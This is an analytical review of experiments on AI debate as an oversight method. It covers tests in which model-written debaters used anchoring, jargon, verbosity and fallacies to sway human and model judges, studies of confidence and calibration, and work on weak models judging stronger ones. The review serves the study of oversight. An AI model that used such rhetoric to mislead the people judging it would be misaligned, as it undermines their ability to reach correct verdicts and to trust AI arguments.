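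Language models wrote all the speeches. Each side retold the facts, made its accusation, and then rebutted the other side's. The sides took turns, with the same side always going first. A whole debate ran roughly 600 to 830 words. Judges never saw the story. The debates had no verified quotes, only an instruction to the debaters not to invent facts.

The judges were people recruited through the online platform Prolific. After a practice debate with feedback, each judge read one debate, picked a side, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and could explain their choice. They earned $4.50, plus a 50-cent bonus for naming the real culprit.

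Each alteration appealed to one of four biases:

- **Anchoring** is the tendency to weigh later evidence against the first information received.
- **Fallacy oversight** is the tendency to accept flawed reasoning as valid.
- **Pro-jargon bias** is the tendency to treat technical or legal-sounding language as a sign of expertise.
- **Verbosity bias** is the tendency to prefer longer answers even when the extra words add nothing.

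Liu and colleagues applied each alteration to each side in turn and wrote two versions each time. With one unaltered debate per story, there were 68 debates in total. They planned for about 20 people to judge each unaltered debate and five to judge each altered one.

Only the altered side's accusation and rebuttal changed, so the opponent never responded to the new rhetoric or pointed out a fallacy in it. The experiment therefore shows how judges react to unchallenged manipulative speeches, and a live opponent might have reduced the effect. It also had no consultancy condition for comparison.

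### Debates that had already moved a model

Liu and colleagues gave each altered debate to six language models before showing it to people. They kept it only if, compared with the unaltered debate, at least one model switched its verdict to the altered side and none switched away. They rewrote every debate that failed. Another model also had to rate both sides' debating as excellent, which removed clumsy speeches.

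The selected speeches were strong enough to switch about 25% of the models' published verdicts to the altered side across the 64 altered debates. In one debate about the trophy, the altered speeches used technical language to accuse the innocent suspect. Five of the six models had named the culprit after the unaltered debate, but none did after the altered one.

The human result therefore applies to rhetoric that researchers had already tested on a stand-in for the judge. Ordinary model-written speeches with a little jargon would probably have less effect. Training a debater against a model that imitates human verdicts would select rhetoric in a similar way, but over many more attempts, and could produce stronger rhetoric. Liu and colleagues told their models which techniques to use, so they didn't test whether debaters would discover them through training.

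### The shift towards the altered side

The analysis asks whether a judge picked side A, the side that spoke first. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if judge $i$ did so and 0 otherwise. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the alteration was on side A, −1 if it was on side B and 0 if neither side was altered. The model is

$$\log\frac{\Pr(Y_i = 1)}{\Pr(Y_i = 0)} = \alpha + \beta X_i.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the judges' general leaning towards side A and $\beta$ is the pull of the alteration, both measured in log-odds. To express the pull in percentage points, Liu and colleagues took half the difference between the predicted vote for side A when it was altered and when its opponent was:

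$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\sigma(\alpha+\beta) - \sigma(\alpha-\beta)\bigr],$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The estimates were 0.448 for $\alpha$ and 0.366 for $\beta$. These predict that 69.3% of judges pick side A when it is altered and 52.0% when side B is, and half of that difference is 8.6 points. The 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points (p = 0.002).

| Altered side | Judges | Picked side A | Predicted by the model |
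|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| Side A, speaking first | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Side B, speaking second | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The model fits the observed votes less well than the p-value might suggest. It treats the alteration as helping both sides equally, which puts the unaltered debates halfway between the two altered groups. But compared with the unaltered debates, side A's vote share was slightly lower when its own speeches were altered and 21 points lower when side B's were. This mismatch may be chance, since only 72 people judged unaltered debates and the margin of error on side A's 70.8% share there is about plus or minus ten points. The rhetoric may also have worked mainly for the side that spoke second. In either case, the 17-point gap between the two altered groups is still the evidence that rhetoric mattered.

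Liu and colleagues registered this hypothesis before collecting data. However, 29 of the 31 people they excluded had read faster than 400 words per minute, a limit that was not in the registered plan. The interval also reflects only variation among judges, not the choice of stories, and a different set of four mysteries might have given a larger or smaller effect.

No single alteration had a statistically significant effect:

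| Alteration | Judges | Shift in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Fallacy oversight | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |
| Pro-jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |

Correcting for the four tests raises every p-value to at least 0.2. With about 75 judges per alteration, the margin of error is around 11 points, so the experiment could not reliably detect an effect of eight or nine points. The four estimates are similar and do not differ significantly (p = 0.956).

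The largest estimate is for verbosity, but it is also the hardest to interpret as a bias. The longer speeches included an additional relevant reason with supporting facts, so a judge who gave them more weight may have been reasoning well.

The alterations did not reduce accuracy, because Liu and colleagues applied them equally to honest and dishonest debaters. The published counts imply that about 51% of verdicts were right in both the altered and unaltered debates. If only dishonest debaters had used the rhetoric, a shift of 8.6 points would have lowered accuracy to about 43%. In training, both sides would have a reason to use the rhetoric, and the effects might partly cancel out, but no debate in the experiment had alterations on both sides.

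An accuracy of 51% also means that the judges learned very little from the debates on average. In the debates about QuALITY stories, the honest debater could usually quote a passage that settled the question. But mystery writers plant clues against innocent suspects, so the dishonest debater has nearly as much material as the honest one.

### Confidence without accuracy

Of the 369 judges, 107 gave their confidence as 6 or 7. Fewer than half of the judges at these levels were right, and accuracy did not rise with confidence anywhere on the scale. If that result covers all 107, at least 54 of them were wrong. About 179 verdicts were wrong in total, so at least 30% of wrong verdicts had a rating of 6 or 7, compared with at most 28% of right ones. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a rating of 75% or more was about twice as common among right verdicts as among wrong ones.

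Keeping only the verdicts rated 6 or 7 would discard 71% of all verdicts without improving accuracy.

Ratings on a seven-point scale are not probabilities, so there is no expected calibration error or Brier score to report. Even so, judges were overconfident if they meant anything above a 50% chance of being right by a 6 or 7. The ratings would be calibrated only if every number on the scale meant a 50% chance, and few people would use a 7 to mean that.

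Confidence was weakly related to siding with the altered speech, with each extra point associated with 19% higher odds of picking that side (p = 0.048). For example, if judges at the midpoint of the scale sided with the altered speech 57% of the time, the trend would predict 69% for judges at 7 and 44% for judges at 1. If this is right, rhetoric is more likely to have influenced a confident verdict, and a payoff that grows with the judge's confidence would reward the rhetoric once through the verdict and again through the confidence.

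The evidence for the trend is thin. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.42, so it only just excludes no effect. Liu and colleagues also ran about 20 exploratory tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and chance alone would be expected to produce about one such result. The rate at which judges sided with the altered speech rose and fell between neighbouring confidence levels instead of climbing steadily. The alterations also did not make judges more confident overall. About 29% gave a rating of 6 or 7 in both the altered and unaltered debates, so at most the rhetoric changed which side the confident judges favoured.

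The judges practiced on only one short debate, after which they learned the right answer but received no feedback on their confidence ratings. Their bonus depended only on the verdict, so they had no financial incentive to rate their confidence honestly. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, trained and filtered their judges for two weeks.

Lack of training cannot be the whole explanation, though. In 2026, Carro and colleagues also recruited judges through Prolific and had each judge a single debate, in their case about science and technology. Their judges' accuracy rose with the confidence threshold, from 61% with no threshold to 75% at a threshold of 85 out of 100.

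The mysteries themselves may explain more of the difference. Among judges who wrote explanations, 72% were right about the quarterback but only 29% about the briefcase. When most people reach the wrong answer, the clues that stand out are probably misleading, and a judge who is persuaded by them will be both sure and wrong. Across stories with both helpful and misleading clues, confidence would reflect how compelling the clues felt and be a poor guide to accuracy. Testing this would require the relation between confidence and accuracy within each story, which Liu and colleagues do not report.

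### The advantage of speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when the honest debater spoke second. The gap was wider in the unaltered debates, at 75% versus 32%. Liu and colleagues conclude that people favour the first speaker. Given the size of the gap, speaking order seems to matter more than any of the rhetoric.

Research on the order of evidence gives reasons to expect the opposite. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports that studies varying the order of evidence within a legal case have had mixed results, though most found a recency effect, in which the latest evidence counts most. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* describes a similar pattern in psychology experiments more generally. Recency usually appears when people judge soon after the last piece of information, and a primacy effect, which favours the earliest,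 appears after a longer delay. Liu and colleagues' judges gave their verdicts straight after reading, when recency is more usual.

A first-speaker advantage is still possible. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes how early information can narrow people's attention and affect how they evaluate what follows. In one experiment it cites, students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict partway through, which influenced their final one. A judge who has just read an accusation of Fiona Duncan may treat the case against the Colonel as an attempt to distract from her.

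Model judges, by contrast, seem to favour the second speaker. In their 2025 experiment on moral dilemmas, Carro and colleagues found that a model judge favoured the second debater when the two spoke in turn. The second debater gets an extra chance to attack and has the last word, which nobody can refute. The six models that screened Liu and colleagues' debates fit this pattern, siding with the first speaker in only nine of their 24 verdicts on the unaltered debates.

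The experiment cannot separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the stories. Liu and colleagues had the honest debater speak first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the briefcase and trophy stories, and never reversed the order within a story. With only two stories in each group, the 22-point gap in judge accuracy could come from speaking order, from the quarterback and necklace mysteries being easier, or from both. To separate the two, they would have to run each story in both orders. In most sequential debates this means generating new speeches, because each one replies to the one before. Liu and colleagues had their models answer a fixed outline of the opponent's case, so they could probably have swapped the speeches with little rewriting.

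The same doubt applies to the human preference for the first speaker, shown in the table of votes. Judges picked the altered side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the first-speaker advantage, but the first speaker also accused a particular person in each story, and that accusation may have been the more convincing one.

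When both debaters write at the same time, as in the QuALITY experiments, neither can use the other's latest speech or have the last word, but the judge still has to read one speech first.

### Judges who noticed the rhetoric

After giving a verdict, judges answered questions about whether either side had used biased reasoning. In the altered debates 55% said they had noticed some, but so did 49% in the unaltered debates, where there was none. Of the 297 judges of altered debates, only 88 (30%) correctly named the altered side, and only 33 (11%) also recognised the kind of alteration. Judges recognised verbosity most often, at 21%, and each of the other three kinds about 8% of the time.

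The 88 judges who named the altered side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = 0.014). Spotting the rhetoric may have helped them resist it, but they were asked about bias only after the verdict. A judge who had already decided against one side had a reason to call it biased, and this alone would produce the same difference. Asking before the verdict would avoid this problem but would also put judges on their guard, which is why Liu and colleagues asked afterwards.

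Judges who spotted the altered side were about as accurate as those who did not (52% against 51%). This is expected when the altered side is honest half the time, since a judge who marks down a speech for its jargon will sometimes reject a false accusation and sometimes a true one. In real debates, noticing manipulation would improve verdicts only if dishonest debaters used it more often than honest ones.

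Judges who said they were familiar with the bias in their debate were as likely to side with the altered speech as judges who were not. Experience of judging or taking part in debates did not improve accuracy, and judges who knew detective stories well were right less often than those who did not (42% against 58%). This difference is barely significant (p = 0.048) and comes from the same set of uncorrected tests as the confidence trend.

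### Physical evidence

Two researchers read the 242 explanations written in English and classified the main reason in each. The 56 judges who relied on physical evidence, such as the marks in the carpet, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges' attention to physical evidence might help them.

Almost all of this advantage comes from one story:

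| Story | Cited physical evidence | Gave another reason |
|---|---|---|
| The quarterback | 12 of 19 right (63%) | 31 of 41 right (76%) |
| The necklace | 29 of 34 right (85%) | 4 of 16 right (25%) |
| The briefcase and the trophy together | 2 of 3 right | 51 of 129 right (40%) |

In the necklace story, the heel marks were the decisive clue, so judges who cited them had found the solution. Judges who relied on who had the opportunity to steal the necklace were right in only two of 13 cases, and many of them blamed the Colonel because of his pockets. One of them, who read a debate with a lengthened accusation against the Colonel, wrote that his pockets made that side's case more persuasive. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. In the two harder stories, hardly any judges cited physical evidence.

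Citing physical evidence did not make judges more resistant to the rhetoric, either. In the altered debates, judges who cited it sided with the altered speech 69% of the time, more often than judges overall. Only judges who based their verdict on an inconsistency in someone's account seemed to resist. Two of these eight judges picked the altered side, but eight is too small a sample to support a conclusion.

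Liu and colleagues also propose using checklists and explicit criteria, which have made judges' decisions more consistent in the courts. A debate judge might have to rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before choosing a side. Liu and colleagues have not tested this. A checklist could stop a judge from deciding on style alone, but it might also make a judge who has weighed a misleading set of clues feel more certain of the wrong suspect, so a test would need to measure confidence as well as accuracy.

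## Judges who already hold a belief on the question

The people who read about the stolen necklace had no opinion of Colonel Barrow before the debate, and most judges in the New York experiment started within five points of 50%. People who oversee AI systems will often start with opinions about medicine, politics or technology, and some of those opinions will be wrong. Two groups of researchers have therefore asked judges what they believed before and after a debate. In both experiments, people were right more often after a debate than after a consultancy. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figures, and some judges who began with a wrong answer became surer of it.

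### What a debate does to a confident mistake

Suppose the arguments in a debate favour the true answer by four to one. A judge who starts at 50% should then end 80% sure of it. By Bayes' rule, a judge who already has an opinion should multiply the odds on the true answer by four, or divide them by four if the arguments favour the false answer by the same margin. The table gives the judge's probability for the false answer.

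| Before the debate | After a debate that favours the truth | After a debate that favours the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 31% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 70% | 37% | 90% |
| 90% | 69% | 97% |

A judge who starts at 50% sides with whichever answer the arguments support. A judge who starts 90% sure of the false answer gives a wrong verdict after both the good debate and the misleading one, and would need evidence stronger than nine to one to change sides. The good debate still lowers this judge's confidence in the false answer to 69%, which cuts the verdict's contribution to the Brier sum from 0.81 to 0.48, but accuracy does not change. After the misleading debate, the same judge is 97% sure of the false answer and gets a logarithmic score of −5.2, compared with −2.3 for the judge who started at 50%.

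Prior beliefs can also protect a judge from reaching a wrong verdict. Someone who starts 90% sure of the correct answer still gives the right verdict after the misleading debate, though with less confidence. Whether prior beliefs help or harm verdicts therefore depends partly on how often those beliefs are right.

All this assumes that judges weigh arguments fairly. Carro and colleagues cite research by Deans-Browne and Singmann, who found that people's prior beliefs affect how good an everyday argument seems to them more than its quality does. A judge with this habit might treat four-to-one evidence as nearly worthless when it contradicts a belief and as overwhelming when it supports one. That judge could finish a good debate more confident in the wrong answer.

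### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people had already made up their minds. They surveyed 650 Americans about their politics and the pandemic. They classed people as sceptical if they believed that COVID-19 was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective, and as mainstream if they held the usual scientific views. They then picked 34 judges from each group.

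The judges had to decide whether claims were true. One was that people who spread the virus without knowing they have it play only a minor role in the pandemic. Another was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. Rahman and colleagues looked for claims on which the wrong answer would seem plausible and existing beliefs might affect a person's first guess. They gave judges a balanced mix of true and false claims.

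Each judge first called the claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds of debate or consultancy followed, with GPT-4o in every expert role, and the judge wrote a comment in each round. The judge then gave a new verdict and confidence rating. The models could cite both reliable articles and misinformation that the researchers had found through web searches, but the judges could not open these sources. GPT-4o had also expanded the search snippets, so a cited passage was not necessarily in the article's own words. The judges' evidence was therefore less dependable than the verified quotes in the QuALITY experiments.

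In the 2025 NeurIPS version of the paper, human judges assessed claims about both COVID-19 and climate change, and debate had an advantage of 4% to 10% over consultancy. In the preprint, people judged only COVID-19 claims, and the accuracy figures below come from that experiment. Rahman and colleagues report the gains for each group and the 70.1%. The other numbers are approximations calculated from these and the published odds ratios.

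| Judges | After consultancy | After debate | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | about 56% | about 71% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | about 64% | about 69% | 4.7 points |
| All | about 60% | 70.1% | about 10 points |

The overall gain on COVID-19 matches the top of the 4% to 10% range, so the gain on climate change was presumably about four points. In the preprint, only model judges evaluated the climate change claims, of which 146 were true and 37 false. A judge who called every claim true would be right 80% of the time, so high accuracy on this set is hard to interpret.

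On COVID-19, mainstream judges did worse than sceptics after a consultancy and about equally well after a debate. Neither the gap after consultancy (p = 0.11) nor the effect of debate on that gap (p = 0.13) was statistically significant, so these results don't establish Rahman and colleagues' suggestion that hearing competing evidence may particularly help people with mainstream views.

A more serious doubt is that some of the ten-point advantage may come from the debate judges' practice and selection. All 68 judges did consultancies first, averaging 6.6 each. Rahman and colleagues then invited 51 of them back for the debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning best. Comparing the debates only with the consultancies that the same 51 people judged would remove the effect of selection, but not of practice.

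### Confidence in answers that stayed wrong

The change in confidence favours debate more clearly than the change in accuracy does. According to the preprint, the judges' Brier score in the COVID-19 experiment improved from 0.272 to 0.231 over a debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 over a consultancy. Before hearing any arguments, both sets of judges scored worse than the 0.25 that a judge would get by always answering 50%.

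A score of 0.335 combined with an accuracy of about 60% means that consultancy judges were far too confident. A judge who reported 91% confidence every time and was right 60% of the time would get the same score. The debate score matches that of a judge who reported 85% every time and was right 70% of the time. That is a large improvement, but a judge with the same accuracy who always reported 70% would have scored 0.21, better than the debate judges. These comparisons treat the ratings as probabilities, which the judges may not have intended.

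Rahman and colleagues also sorted the judges into four groups by whether they were right before and after the session. Judges who went from wrong to right are the successes. Judges who went from right to wrong are the harmful reversals, which debate reduced compared with consultancy. Judges who were right both times should gain confidence if the session is working. The most worrying group for a reader of verdicts is the judges who were wrong both times, because their mistake is harder to notice if they become more confident.

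Mainstream judges in this last group became 20.0% more confident after a consultancy and 9.9% more confident after a debate. If these are points on the rating scale, a judge who began at 60 would end at about 80 after a consultancy, where a wrong verdict adds 0.64 to the Brier sum, and at about 70 after a debate, where it adds 0.49.

A plausible cause of the difference is that in about half of consultancies the adviser defends the false claim, so a judge who already believes it hears no opposing argument, whereas in a debate someone always argues against it. GPT-4o debaters also challenged beliefs with conflicting evidence in about two thirds of claims, compared with 43% to 56% for GPT-4o consultants, according to the two language models that classified the speeches.

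The table of odds above implies that a judge who starts out wrong and hears a debate that favours the truth should either change sides or become less sure. On average, though, these judges did neither. Some may have heard a weak case from the honest debater, and others may have discounted a strong one.

Grouping judges by their final answer also raises the measured confidence of those who stay wrong. Suppose 100 judges are 60% sure of a false answer, and a debate moves half of them to 80% and the other half to 40%. The judges at 40% have changed sides, so they count as corrected. The others count as having stayed wrong, and their confidence has risen 20 points, although the average probability that all 100 judges give the false answer is still 60%. A rise in this group therefore doesn't prove that debate strengthens false beliefs. Testing that would require following everyone who started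 out wrong, including those who changed their minds.

### Model judges given a person's opinions

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the COVID-19 claims while playing a participant from the human experiment. Its instructions described that person's age, gender, education, home area, politics and pandemic beliefs. In one version, the debaters received the same description and could tailor their arguments to it.

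| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, without a persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

When both debaters knew the judge's beliefs, judge accuracy was about a point higher, so this knowledge did not help the dishonest debater overall.

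It is unclear why a persona, which often included false beliefs, should make a model more accurate. Personas also did not bring the model's verdicts on debates closer to people's. GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges with accuracies of 70% and 77% who made mistakes independently would agree about 61% of the time, so we would expect most of this agreement even if the model had learned nothing about the people it was imitating. Personas did increase agreement in consultancies, from 52.2% to 64.7%.

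A model playing a sceptic who is sure that vaccines do not work may reject a falsehood that the real sceptic would accept. The model's higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that it can predict which falsehoods would persuade the person. This is a problem for developers who might want to use such models in place of human judges during training because they are cheap and accurate.

### A single debate on an unfamiliar technology

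In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one session to avoid practice effects. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in living things). For each topic they wrote one true and one false general belief, and ten pairs of more specific statements that followed from them.

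One topic was supersonic aircraft. Someone who believes none ever existed is likely to think American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research. Someone who knows they existed is more likely to accept the true statement that the policy restricted an existing market. The researchers recruited judges so that about half held the true general belief and half the false one, which let them look for changes of mind in both directions.

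Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, writing simultaneously. Each copy's arguments had to fit the general belief behind its statement. Judges picked a statement and rated their confidence before and after. The researchers ran five conditions with 507 people. In three, they asked judges about the same statements again after an ordinary debate, and in two of these the judges then discussed the question in a group. In the fourth, they asked about a related subtopic after the debate, and in the fifth a consultant replaced the debaters.

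The table covers the judges' answers before and after the arguments, leaving out the group discussions. The judge counts are the smallest that fit the published percentages.

| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
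| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

The main finding is that judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Right answers went from 38 to 53, so debate corrected 15 more judges than it misled. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed, whereas consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate. The p-values are corrected for the number of tests, which can raise the p-value of a modest result to 1.0.

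The judges in this condition happened to start with accuracy well below 50%, which left them more room to improve. If they had ignored the debate and answered again by tossing a coin, their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points on average. Their final accuracy was 57.6%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it does not by itself show that they did better than chance.

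The judges in the two group conditions can be included in the estimate, because they also read a debate and answered alone before any discussion. Together, the three conditions contain 324 judges, of whom 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% afterwards, with a margin of error of about five points on the second figure. This gain of about ten points is a more reliable estimate than the 16 points in the headline result, and it is better evidence that people learn something from a debate. Judges who read a consultancy were right 48.8% of the time afterwards, ten points less often than those who read a debate, but there were only 80 of them, so the margin of error on that difference is about twelve points.

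### Whether a correction spreads to related questions

Carro and colleagues also wanted to know whether judges who changed their minds about one statement would answer better on another about the same topic. After reading the debate on American policy, for instance, a judge might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed would have a reason to choose the commercial flight.

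The judges were right on 50.6% of the original questions and 58.4% of the related ones. The researchers say that the benefit transfers, but the p-value for the 58.4% against chance is 1.0. Without the correction for multiple tests it would be about 0.14, still weak evidence. They also point out that judges did about as well on the related question as judges who answered the original one after a debate. The confidence interval for that difference runs from about 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, so it is compatible with both full transfer and none. The 50.6% and 58.4% also come from different questions, so some of the gap between them could be because the questions after the debate were easier.

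### Confidence before and after the debate

Unlike the detective-story judges, Carro and colleagues' judges were right more often when they were highly confident after a debate. Across the simple debate and human-group conditions, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among verdicts with a confidence rating of 75 or more. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy by only one more percentage point, and 27.6% of the verdicts met it.

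These percentages fit a pool of 217 verdicts, 84 of them wrong. Sixty verdicts had a rating of at least 85, and 15 of those were wrong. If a rating of 85 meant an 85% chance of being right, no more than about nine should have been wrong. Of all the wrong verdicts, 18% had a rating this high, compared with 34% of the right ones. High confidence was nearly twice as common when the judge was right, which makes it about as informative as the ratings in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Keeping only the verdicts rated at least 85 would remove many errors, but a quarter of those kept would still be wrong.

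The researchers also compared judges by their confidence before the debate, splitting them at the median rating, at 50 and at 70. In each split, the less confident judges gained about four to five points more in accuracy, but none of the differences was statistically significant (all p > .15). Bayes' rule predicts a difference in this direction for judges who begin with a wrong answer, since a weakly held mistake takes less evidence to overturn.

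The split also groups judges who were confident and right with judges who were confident and wrong. A judge who is already right cannot become more accurate, so if confident judges were right more often at the start, they would gain less even if debate corrected wrong beliefs equally well at every level of confidence. Separating judges by both their first answer and their first confidence rating would show how debate affects those who were confident and wrong. With 217 judges in total, that group may be too small for a clear result.

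Combining verdicts improved accuracy more than discussion did. Majority votes by groups of judges were right 62.5% of the time after a debate, up from 43.1% before. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, which would mean that weighting by confidence produced only two more correct decisions than simple voting. Discussing the question after the debate left people's accuracy almost unchanged.

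### Language models that do not correct themselves

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges. Without instructions about beliefs, the models answered most questions correctly before the debate, presumably because they had seen the facts in training. After the debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, the only significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. None of the three open models improved significantly in any version of the test.

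To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers then told each model to take either the true or the false general belief. The instructions for Claude Sonnet 4 worked almost completely, as the accuracy before each session shows:

| Belief given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% to 93.4% | 92% to 75% |
| False | 13.1% to 8.1% | 11% to 21% |

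After a debate in which a capable advocate argued for each answer, the model was more likely to give the answer that fitted its assigned belief, whether that belief was true or false. Consultancy moved it in both directions, probably because in half of the sessions the only adviser argued against its assigned belief. When the assigned belief was false, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

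Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. That would explain why the model judges gained so little, and why model judges who had not read the QuALITY stories gained more. But their experiment is not a clean test of the idea, because the instructions told the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false answer may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognise the better argument.

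The researchers found a similar tendency to agree when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts after a debate. Judges in the minority switched sides much more often than those in the majority (25.1% against 8.2%). Minority judges with the true belief switched more often than those with the false one, despite reporting higher confidence (81.5 against 78.7). The difference in switching could be due to chance (p = .22), and it reversed when panels combined different models with different personas. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven judges, but had no significant effect in panels of identical judges.

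## Weak language models judging stronger ones

Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their judges' only disadvantage was not having the story, while a real supervisor might also reason less well than the debaters. Since 2024, researchers have simulated this weaker reasoning by having weak language models judge debates between stronger ones. Debate helps some of these judges but not the weakest, and in the most detailed experiments the judge's final view is usually the one that a single other model, the critic, had already led it to.

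### Nine tasks and four judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, was the first broad test. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, as in the QuALITY experiments. In five others, covering exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and very hard science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth combined text with images.

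Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in every debate and consultancy. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debates had three rounds, and in each round each debater wrote four arguments and submitted the one it rated most persuasive.

Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy on all the tasks. But a consultant with an assigned answer is wrong half of the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. A harder comparison is with the judge answering alone, without any arguments:

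| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When judges couldn't read the text, debate gave most of them facts they lacked, though every judge did better still when it could read the text itself. When nothing was hidden, debate helped little or not at all. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to learn because it was as capable as the debaters. They also suspect that training favours direct questions, which models see far more often than debate transcripts.

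Asking judges to reason in writing before answering either lowered their accuracy or did not change it. A weak judge may rely on its own poor reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the transcript.

### Getting a probability out of a model

A person can be asked for a percentage. With a language model, the usual method is to look at the probabilities it computes for the next token, a word or piece of a word. Suppose the judge must reply "1" or "2", and the model gives these replies the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. Its confidence in the first answer is

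$$c = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_1 - \ell_2)}},$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the logarithms of the two probabilities. A gap of 3 between the logarithms means 95% confidence.

Some companies do not let outside users see token probabilities. A researcher can instead ask the model to state its confidence, or ask it the same question many times and count the replies. If 17 of 20 replies are "1", the confidence is 85%. The three methods can give different results for the same verdict, and they differ most when the judge reasons in writing first, because the probability of the final token then depends heavily on what the model has just written. A judge that wavered for a page and then wrote "so the first answer is right" will usually give "1" a probability near 100%. Repeating the whole process, including the reasoning, captures more of the doubt.

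Kenton and colleagues asked their judges to answer only "1" or "2". They report accuracy, how often each side won and how persuasive each debater was, but not probabilities or calibration. Their experiment therefore can't show how sure a judge was of a wrong verdict. The closest measure is how often judges adopt a wrong answer that the stronger model believes.

### Wrong answers the stronger model believes

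To measure this, the team used the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. For open consultancy, they counted only consultancies in which the consultant argued for that answer. For open debate, they called the debater who defended it the protagonist and checked whether the judge sided with the protagonist. They reused existing transcripts, so the model had been assigned its side instead of choosing it.

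The model's own answer was correct in 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images. In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

Whether debate improves accuracy over open consultancy depends on how often the stronger model is right. If it is right on a share $q$ of questions, debate breaks even when it gains $q/(1-q)$ points of accuracy on the model's wrong answers for every point it loses on the right ones. That is 7.3 points for questions with a hidden text, 5.3 for other text questions and 2.4 for questions with images. Open consultancy gave higher accuracy on the hidden-text tasks. On the others, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both methods,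 and weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

A developer who uses verdicts as training labels may still prefer debate, since rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. In open consultancy, the judge tends to agree with whatever the consultant believes, so training would reinforce the consultant's existing mistakes.

Judges also adopted wrong answers more often when the consultant chose them itself than when researchers assigned them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, so the judge is likely to struggle with them too. Experiments that assign answers at random may therefore make wrong answers look easier to catch than they would be in practice.

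### A small gain from stronger debaters

The team also compared five debaters of different strength. All won more often when they defended the correct answer. On tasks with a hidden text, judges were somewhat more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. On text tasks with nothing hidden, the differences between debaters were less clear, as were the differences in judges' accuracy. Choosing the best of four arguments made Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive but did not significantly improve verdicts. The strong effect that Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY may therefore depend on judges needing information from the debaters.

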